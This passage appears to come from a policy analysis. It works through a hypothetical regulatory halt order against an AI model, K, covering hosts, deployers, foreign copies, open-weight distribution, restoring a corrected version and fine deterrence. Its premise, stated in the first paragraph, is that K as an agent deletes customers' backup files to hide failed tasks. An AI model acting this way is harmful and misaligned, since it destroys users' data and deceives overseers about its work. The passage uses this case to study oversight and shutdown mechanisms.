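Suppose an American developer offers a closed model, K, on its own service and through two cloud hosts. Tests show that when K works as an agent, it sometimes deletes a customer's backup files to hide a failed task, but it doesn't do this when it only answers questions. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law allowing layered halt orders.

At 9 am on Monday, the regulator orders the developer and both hosts to stop K from using outside tools by 1 pm. That gives them four hours, about as long as it took to remove Fable 5 from Amazon's service. Each company checks that the order is genuine. People can still ask K questions, because the developer can tell which requests give K access to tools. If it couldn't, it would have to withdraw K completely.

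The regulator also sends the order to registered deployers. A hospital group that uses K to manage appointments stops the agent, cancels its pending tasks and returns to an older system. It has to certify these steps by Tuesday morning and keep the logs. The regulator checks a sample of deployers, because one may have switched off the main product but forgotten a second tool that uses K.

A company in Berlin also loses the agent if its requests go to the developer's servers, even though nobody sent it an order. An order about the developer's own servers would probably avoid a legal problem that arose with Fable 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it is unclear whether a foreigner's remote use of a model counts as an export. American export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software, and the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend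 them to cover it.

If one of the hosts runs K in Frankfurt, the American regulator may still be able to order the host's American parent company to stop running it. A German regulator might object if it wasn't consulted before the service stopped. The two regulators could issue matching orders on the same day, as EASA and the FAA did for the A320, but AI has no equivalent of aircraft registration for determining which country is responsible for a model in use.

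The developer then trains a correction and gives the regulator the test results. The regulator lifts the order for the corrected version only, and the hosts restore that version. The order should state what evidence is enough, because Perez found that none of the AI laws he examined specifies who may authorise a return to service.

Foreign customers may not come back. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Chinese models, especially open-weight ones that customers can run themselves, will be an attractive backup for some uses. Matching orders from several governments would reduce but not remove the feeling that one country can switch off another's services.

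### The same order for an open-weight model

Now suppose K's weights have been free to download for six months. The developer can disable K on its own service within the same four hours. It can also remove the official download, publish a warning and release a corrected version. But it doesn't know who has the old version, and it can't disable tools on machines it doesn't control.

Both hosts remove K from their catalogues. They also forward the order to customers who rent bare machines and suspend the few workloads that the regulator can identify. Model-sharing sites should also receive the order, since other people may have uploaded copies and altered versions of K. Perez found no AI law directed at such sites.

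The hospital group has a copy on its own computers, so it must find it, turn it off and certify that it did. The group may also have bought scheduling software that contains a renamed version of K. The supplier would have to trace the model's origin and warn its customers. Hopkins and Klyman (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the conventional practices that help companies identify, isolate and correct such failures.

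The American order doesn't bind the company in Berlin that runs its own copy. Only European or German authorities could require it to stop, and they would need their own legal grounds. A hobbyist in either country might never hear of the order.

The daily fine would also be a weak deterrent for companies that expect to escape notice. If a deployer kept K running on its own computers for ten days, and had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, its expected fine would be:

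0.05 × $750,000 = $37,500

If replacing K would cost a company more than that, it would save money by breaking the order, unless it feared that K might damage the company's files.
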